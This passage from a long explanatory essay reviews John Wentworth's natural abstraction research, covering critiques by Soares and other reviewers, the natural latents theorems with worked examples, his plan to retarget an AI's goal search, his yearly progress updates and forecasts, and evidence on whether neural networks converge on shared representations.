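Soares reached the same point through a later version of the theorem, in which one repeatedly forgets a single variable and redraws it based on the others, and whatever survives counts as redundant information. Soares built a counterexample that repeated the same variable. Wentworth replied that the variables all had to be different, which meant that the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then found an infinite case in which the mutual information in the limit did not equal the limit of the finite values. He wanted to know whether ordinary concepts such as "window"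 have a status anything like that of energy, and objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" Soares complained that Wentworth's equations worked at infinity but broke down in finite approximations, whereas physicists often use equations with the opposite problem.

The whispering version does have one finite consequence. If the first player receives 10 bits about the original, at most 100 later steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more, because the total loss cannot exceed 10 bits. But a thousand steps that each lose a hundredth of a bit would also lose all 10 bits, so this result falls well short of a theory of windows.

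Wentworth conceded the main point, writing to Soares that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations". He added that their conversations had taken place when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at its highest, but he doubted that this explained all of their disagreement.

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised two further problems that better approximations would not solve. One is that information theory does not account for how much computation it takes to use information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the output can contain all the information in the input. Two minds could therefore share all their information about the world and still be unable to translate each other's concepts. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had spent the past month on the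 problem.

The other problem is that redundancy depends on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either reveals something about the other. In the reviewers' example, this redundancy disappears if one instead records the particles' center of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth answered that the universe has a strongly preferred division, into local patches of space and time, and that it makes no sense to use variables that scramble five distant patches together. One of the reviewers replied that physicists use the center of mass all the time. I think locality does rule out most of the strange choices, but the center of mass is an awkward case for Wentworth because it is an ordinary variable that isn't local.

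The reviewers also worried about the shortage of experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly empirical and had begun the theory to test it, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that for the details he was still unsure of, it was hard to know what an experiment was measuring. This reasonably explains why the experiments were difficult, but it left outsiders with little to check.

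Chan, Lang and Jenner thought abstraction was important for alignment but were not convinced that a theory of it had to come first. People can do a lot of useful probability, for example, without the measure theory that makes it rigorous. The reviewers disagreed with Wentworth more directly about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth thought current methods recovered a network's procedure without establishing what its parts referred to. The reviewers believed researchers could work this out as they went, by tracing what the network does with its known inputs. Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a circuit with known inputs, so if that were enough there would be no problem left to solve. He granted that the approach had worked for small circuits such as edge detectors, and the reviewers agreed that it gets much harder as circuits grow.

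The reviewers also wanted more precise statements and more engagement with existing research. Wentworth said that he added formality only when he believed it was the right kind, and that academic habits favor work that is easy to defend over finding the truth quickly. The reviewers sympathized, but thought greater precision would have helped him find the truth faster.

Soares's harshest criticism was that Wentworth oversold his results. Soares found the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem unhelpful because it assumes that a short summary exists, which is what he wanted explained. When Wentworth wrote that theorems supported a claim, Soares expected to be able to trace the claim back to the mathematics but could not. Another reader, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled, because Wentworth always said that nothing was robust yet.

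Soares also found an error in one of Wentworth's arguments about markets, which is relevant to the claim that the mathematics of ideal agents needs revision. Wentworth had argued that a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. In his example, Alice refuses a deal in which she loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Bob then refuses the same deal with the roles reversed, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that capable traders would accept both deals and settle up privately, or sign a contract before they knew whom the first deal would favor. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. Soares counted this in Wentworth's favor and remained enthusiastic about the direction of the research.

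### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell presented a new framework that handled approximation, "a major piece missing previously". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), published two years after the reviews, gave the theory its cleanest form. In it, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

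A natural latent satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* over variables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common. A latent Λ′ satisfies *redundancy* if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. For example, the color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because any sizable chunk of the gas reveals it and distant chunks have nothing else in common once it is known.

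The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant. Then Λ′ can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values are also independent. But these values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. Λ′ is therefore constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

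The argument survives small errors, which is where the earlier theorems failed. Let ε_med be the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ that remains after one knows Λ, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after one sees either X₁ or X₂ alone. Then:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

This bound holds for two finite observations and requires no limit.

The translatability theorem follows quickly. Assume that Alice's latent and Bob's are both mediators. If Alice's is also redundant, it can be computed from Bob's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent can be computed from any mediator Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must then be computable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition. So a mediator can be computed from every other mediator exactly when it is a natural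 latent. If both agents use natural latents, each latent can be computed from the other.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the central theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a perfect mediator, because the two batches are independent for anyone who knows it. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same one. The median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens 6% of the time, and in those cases the uncertainty about it is up to one bit. An exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits on average.

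Neither variable in this example is a very good natural latent. The two batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information, of which the median accounts for only about one. The bias accounts for all of it, but a single batch does not determine the bias precisely. A second batch halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are.

### What the repair leaves open

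Natural latents resolve the objection about infinity, but they do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent apart from some feature that always matches. Suppose two instruments each display a two-digit number, with the same random first digit and unrelated second digits. The first digit is an exact natural latent. If the second instrument shows the wrong first digit one time in a hundred, there is no exact natural latent. The first instrument's first digit is still a good approximate one, with an error of about 0.11 bits, compared with the 3.3 bits of information in the digit.

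Low redundancy error is harder to achieve with continuous quantities. For two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, any latent that fully accounts for what they share has an average redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This minimum rises toward half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, although half a bit matters less when the quantities share a lot of information.

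The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is harder to satisfy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in June 2024, had shown that approximate agreement is not enough. In its counterexample, a line carries a million random bits from X₁ to X₂. Alice is almost certain that the line works perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs pure noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would bring either to the other's view, a tiny amount compared with the million bits sent. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty, and both satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

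Several commenters doubted that this was a flaw. One argued that a single decisive experiment can change a scientist's concepts, even though its result may take very few bits to state. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis about the line. Wentworth and Lorell also found other natural latents for the same example whose values the two agents interpret in nearly the same way, to within about 100 bits. In July 2024 they proved a general bound for latents of this kind, but it gets weaker as the number of variables grows, and they called it mediocre. The gap matters for alignment because a very capable AI will not make exactly the same predictions as people.

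The theorem also assumes that the agents divide their observations in the same way, so the reviewers' example of the two particles still applies. Their objection about computation applies too, because the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and computing that function might be as hard as breaking a cipher.

The supporting mathematics has needed correction too. Redundancy has a looser, "stochastic" form, in which X₂ adds nothing about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa, but neither has to determine it. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, but the stricter, deterministic kind have a stronger guarantee. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which was meant to prove that if an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic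 one does too. Two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that a theorem the proof relied on was false. Wentworth and Lorell then wrote in a note added to the forum version of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a "fatal flaw".

Lorell (2025) repaired the underlying theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by measuring errors differently, but was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure. A new proof of the August result appeared on 11 August 2026. The two main theorems about translation never depended on that result, but for a year it was unclear how widely they applied.

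The theorems do not prove the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they do not establish that minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that minds do. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observations share, so a system with limited capacity would tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observation reveals alone, so a system that cannot rely on any single input would tend to track it. Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival theory called condensation. A March 2026 post that links to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the two theories.

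There may also be too many natural latents. Soares suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would include many other things, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would decide which of them it noticed. A commenter similarly complained that, under the theory, obscure microbe species have the same standing as things people care about. Wentworth answered that some latents are natural over much larger regions of space and time than others. But the size of the region is a poor guide to importance, since the temperature of the Pacific is natural over a far larger region than a person's happiness.

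## Whether the research has paid off, 2022 to 2026

Around the end of every year since 2021, Wentworth has published an alignment plan or an update to it, so readers can compare his progress with his own expectations. The fullest statement, *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), describes two steps. Researchers first clear up enough of their confusion about agency and abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts, using methods that keep working on new systems. They then look through those concepts for a good alignment target and "retarget the search" toward it.

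Retargeting assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose planning process, which accepts a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. Researchers who found where the AI stores its goal could replace that goal with another of the AI's own concepts, such as its concept of what people want, without having to write down a definition of human values. But they would have to be sure they had found the right concept, because the AI would then optimize hard for whatever they chose.

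Wentworth thinks current methods cannot give that assurance. One technique picks out simple components of a network's weights that seem to match a human concept, and then edits them. Such components usually represent several unrelated things. Wentworth attributes this to researchers choosing units that are easy to measure instead of discovering the ones the network uses, whereas many people conclude that networks are inherently messy. He hopes for a "grand theorem" that would establish which structures in a trained system match the natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers could then build what he calls a pragmascope. They would train a network on some environment, find the structures the theorem identifies, and translate them into a list of what the environment contains.

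By the end of 2025 Wentworth had neither the theorem nor the instrument, though his updates give some idea of his progress toward them.

### Theory ahead of practice

In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of succeeding in time, and guessed that he had 10 to 15 years. He hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to neural networks. Privately he expected the whole plan to take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice.

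The algorithms were not ready on time. Wentworth and another researcher tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and basically failed. He had more success with a small network that generates images of handwritten digits, though he later explained that he had aimed only to "move any stuff in any natural way at all". In his update for 2022, he wrote that theory had progressed considerably faster than expected and practice mildly slower. He called this a "potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality", but thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

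Natural latents removed the main mathematical obstacle in 2023, because they allow for approximation. Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would edit natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If these latents matched human concepts, a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They planned to turn a working version into a simple product, so that they could judge the theory by users' reactions. To save time, they tried the easiest and crudest option at each step. They thought it would probably fail, but expected to learn from the failure.

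The editor did not work very well, and they learned little from it. At the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that they now considered the project "a pretty major mistake". A failed shortcut is weak evidence against the theory, since even correct theories can take years to apply. The lack of useful feedback is more worrying, because Wentworth was relying on such projects to correct his mistakes. The new mathematics had not yet visibly improved the images either. Wentworth told a commenter that the results were about as good as those from the digit network two years earlier, although he had been aiming much higher this time.

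The pair also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Simulating a fluid at several scales requires deciding which averages to carry from the fine scale to the coarse one, and people currently work these out by hand. A theory of natural latents should make it possible to find them automatically. Wentworth thought an ideal version would make all existing fluid simulators obsolete, but by the end of 2024 the work had yielded nothing notable. Fluid simulation would have been an unusually clear test of the theory, because engineers can measure a simulator's speed and accuracy without agreeing on what a concept is.

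Wentworth had also become less hopeful about the rest of the field. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that alignment researchers would converge, within a year or two, on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Two years later he had largely given up on a shared paradigm, and his probability of a good outcome had fallen to "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this was plausible because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and a working product might speed them up again. He also thought their results far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

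### Images before language

Wentworth chose an image generator because he wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network learns. A sentence about a dog is already somebody's description, but a network that produces pictures has to build its dogs out of much simpler patterns, which are the ones he wants to study. He called the field's focus on language models a mistake.

Other researchers disagreed in the comments. One argued that networks should learn by much the same general laws from text and images, and that interpretability was still too immature for the difference to matter. Another thought text was better to study because it is closer to the concepts people reason with, whereas an image is a grid of pixels showing one angle. Wentworth answered that the step from pixels to objects was perhaps the main thing researchers needed to understand. He also worried that findings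 about today's networks would stop being relevant once developers used the networks differently.

When a reader asked how natural latents might lead to safety applications, Wentworth replied that anyone trying to apply them directly to language models was "probably very deeply confused" about abstraction, language and agency. He intends to finish the core theory first. This fits his view of text, but it means he has no near-term plan to test the theory on language models, the kind of system most alignment researchers study.

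### The search for another foothold

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) wrote that natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem. His main work was now to find the next foothold. He did not know what it would look like, but he described two ways of searching for it.

In the "territory-first" approach, Wentworth starts from the physical world and looks for other systems that, like the gas in a box, have the same best summary for every observer. His existing results help to identify which variables belong in a high-level description and, to some extent, how to divide it, for instance into a circuit's separate wires and transistors. They are much less help in finding the laws that relate those variables, and they provide no way to fill in the details. Even someone who knows everything that matters at long range about a scene cannot generate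 a realistic small patch of it without first generating a realistic border for the patch, and Wentworth does not know how to generate that border.

He also wants to explain why almost every technical diagram consists of boxes joined by lines. If that format suits all natural abstractions, he would like to prove it. A commenter suggested a less flattering explanation, that people can keep track of only a few interacting causes. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows and no reader could follow it. If so, the format reflects the limits of human minds and is poor evidence about the territory. (Another commenter thought that a rougher explanation, of why it is −98 and not −108, might fit in a textbook.)

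In the "mind-first" approach, researchers would train several network designs on images or video of physical systems, find out how each represents what it has seen, and look for what the representations have in common. Ideally they would discover how patterns become encoded in a network without knowing the patterns in advance, and could then read natural abstractions out of any trained network. Wentworth considers this approach much less developed. He expects it to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of the parameter settings that fit its data well.

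One commenter thought the basic version of that theory was the wrong picture because it describes an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves from one setting to others nearby. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. Step-by-step training can find it only by luck, and the number of steps scales roughly as e^(1000c), where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the same solution in chunks of at most 50 parts, with each chunk useful on its own, the number scales only as e^(50c). The commenter had neither worked this out properly nor tested it. If it is right, the concepts that networks share will depend on how they learn as well as on the world, so a theory of the world alone could not predict them.

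Wentworth privately estimated that the core concepts would take until about the end of 2024. A year after that date, he called the mind-first problem "wide open" in his yearly update. That update was still his latest as of early December 2026, though he had posted the previous two on 31 December.

### The forecasts of December 2024

How much the delay matters depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. At the end of 2024, much of the excitement in AI was about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wentworth asked whether such models would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves autonomously and across the board. His median guess, which he held without much confidence, was that they would not and that the excitement was very overblown. In that case, he expected criticality to take about ten more years and thought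 another AI winter, a collapse of interest and investment, was likely within about a year. If the excitement was justified, he expected criticality in two to three years.

There was no AI winter in this period. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Outside evaluators have also begun to examine the pace of AI research. METR, which studies the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, has published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

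Wentworth predicted a winter only if the excitement was overblown, so the absence of one could mean that he was wrong about the excitement or wrong about what would follow. It isn't possible to tell which from revenue, because revenue doesn't measure whether AI can improve itself. His two-to-three-year window for the other scenario runs from December 2026 to December 2027. A commenter on the 2025 update suggested a middle case, in which progress continues but criticality is still about five years away.

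In both *The Plan* and *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth wrote that he would change strategy only when 18 to 24 months remained, and would then put something together from the best understanding available. If the faster scenario is correct, that point came between December 2024 and mid-2026. In the 2025 update, he still planned to work on foundations until very late. He accepted that AI would have to do some of the research if time was short, but thought the bottleneck would be whether people understood enough to tell real progress from "slop". This is a reasonable argument for understanding alignment better, but it supports natural latents in particular only if they help people judge such research, which so far is a prediction. AI assistance might also provide some of the extra productivity that Wentworth and Lorell needed.

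### Critics of the 2025 update

One commenter doubted that the plan could work even if natural abstractions exist, because concepts such as love, humor and perhaps consciousness may be natural only for minds built like human ones. This differs from the earlier dispute over whether values are messy, since a concept could be tidy in a human mind and still be unnatural for an AI. How people revise their values as they learn and reflect may also depend on how their minds work. The AI would then need an indirect target, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The commenter did not expect an AI to form that concept without being taught it, and could not see how anyone would point a planning process at it. Someone else replied that having a concept and being able to point at it are separate problems, and that a humanlike design would help only with the first.

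The same critic thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake that Francis Bacon criticized in the followers of Aristotle. To this critic, natural latents also didn't seem to distinguish particular objects, such as one tree, from categories, such as "tree", a distinction taught in introductory linguistics courses. A second critic described the work as understanding "some extremely toy cases a bit better", and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. This critic estimated that roughly 10,000 people in history had advanced the understanding of concepts about as much as Wentworth and Lorell had, but could be persuaded that the number was nearer 1,000.

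Both nevertheless thought highly of Wentworth. The first was unsure that the mathematics was useful but ranked him third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter, and cited *Why Agent Foundations?* as one of the reasons. The second said he was very likely in the top ten for understanding of alignment. They praised his clear thinking about the problem, which a reader can value without believing that natural latents will solve it.

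The second critic mainly objected to retargeting itself. The critic argued that people's values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships, with no single place where a goal is written. The critic imagined editing a person to devote their life to proving a famous conjecture and then carry out a bizarre plan with the proof. After a century of neuroscience, the critic thought, researchers might be able to make someone work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but the person's other values would then take over again. The critic expected the first human-level AI to be similar.

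A defender of retargeting replied that people can imagine having a very different goal and plan for it nearly as well as they plan for their own. Over short periods, the ability to plan seems almost independent of the goal. People also solve hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and the same planning machinery has to work on each in turn. Anyone who could intervene in that process might be able to redirect it permanently to a different goal.

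The critic accepted this for short periods but not for long ones. Suppose someone edits a person to spend 50 years on a desert island working on one problem in number theory. The person will eventually wonder why they are doing it. Removing their capacity to ask would probably ruin the mathematics, because solving a hard problem depends on freely asking which questions are worth pursuing. False memories of a promised reward might keep the person working, but if such a reward would motivate them, the researchers could offer a real one. After several hours looking for a method, the critic had become somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, especially if the researchers could keep editing the person as they worked.

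The exchange supports a limited form of retargeting, in which an AI can be pointed at one research task after another. That would be useful, but Wentworth's plan requires a goal that persists while the AI learns and reconsiders what it is doing. Both sides argued mostly from human psychology, so the question remains open and depends on how developers build future systems.

### Whether networks converge

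The natural abstraction hypothesis could be true even if Wentworth's plan fails. The best-known evidence for convergence comes from other researchers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reported what they called anecdotal evidence that several image-recognition networks of different designs had developed the same simple features, such as detectors for edges and curves. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Roughly, two networks have similar representations if they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike.

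Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, accepted that networks are converging but offered a simpler explanation. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people chose to write. Both kinds of data describe the same human-scale world, so we should expect the models to form similar representations. Edge detectors are close to the best way of encoding any image, so their presence in many networks is weak evidence that networks will also represent dogs or trees similarly. A network trained only on quantum simulations or on protein folding might form concepts with no human counterpart.

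She also challenged Wentworth's gas example. Physicists define a gas's entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements that look the same at some chosen level of detail, and different choices give different entropies. Temperature also corresponds to different things in a gas of molecules and a gas of light. Neither point weakens Wentworth's version much. His example relies on energy, which is conserved at every level of detail, and a natural latent has to be inferable from different parts of a system, whatever those parts are made of. Her argument that physics is a patchwork of theories that do not join smoothly across scales is harder to answer. The theorem about translating between two agents assumes that they observe the same variables, so it does not guarantee translation between minds that observe the world at different scales.

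A commenter on Stakenborg's post reported mixed results from training networks to learn which items occur near one another in a sequence. A network that could memorize its training text reached 97% accuracy, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. The same design, trained on a text too large to memorize, reached only about 43% but sorted unseen novels into coherent groups. Shuffling the order of the text removed 95% of the signal, which suggests that the network had learned something about sequence and not just word counts. The method also worked on gene-expression data, where shared human writing is a less obvious explanation for the result. The experiments did not test whether independently trained networks arrive at the same concepts, but they fit Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument that a system with limited capacity would favor natural latents.

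The cause of convergence matters most for alignment if training changes. As long as developers train AI mainly on human data, shared data may be enough to give it many recognizable concepts. Stakenborg pointed out that this is a fact about current training methods and offers less assurance than a law about all minds would.

None of this evidence depended on Wentworth's theorems. Olah and colleagues published before the concept of natural latents existed, and Huh and colleagues did not use it. Stakenborg called the theorems genuine contributions and disputed only the claim that the important features of reality satisfy their conditions. To connect the evidence to the theorems, researchers would have to show that the features networks share are natural latents, or use the theory to find concepts that other methods miss. The image editor was an attempt to find such concepts.
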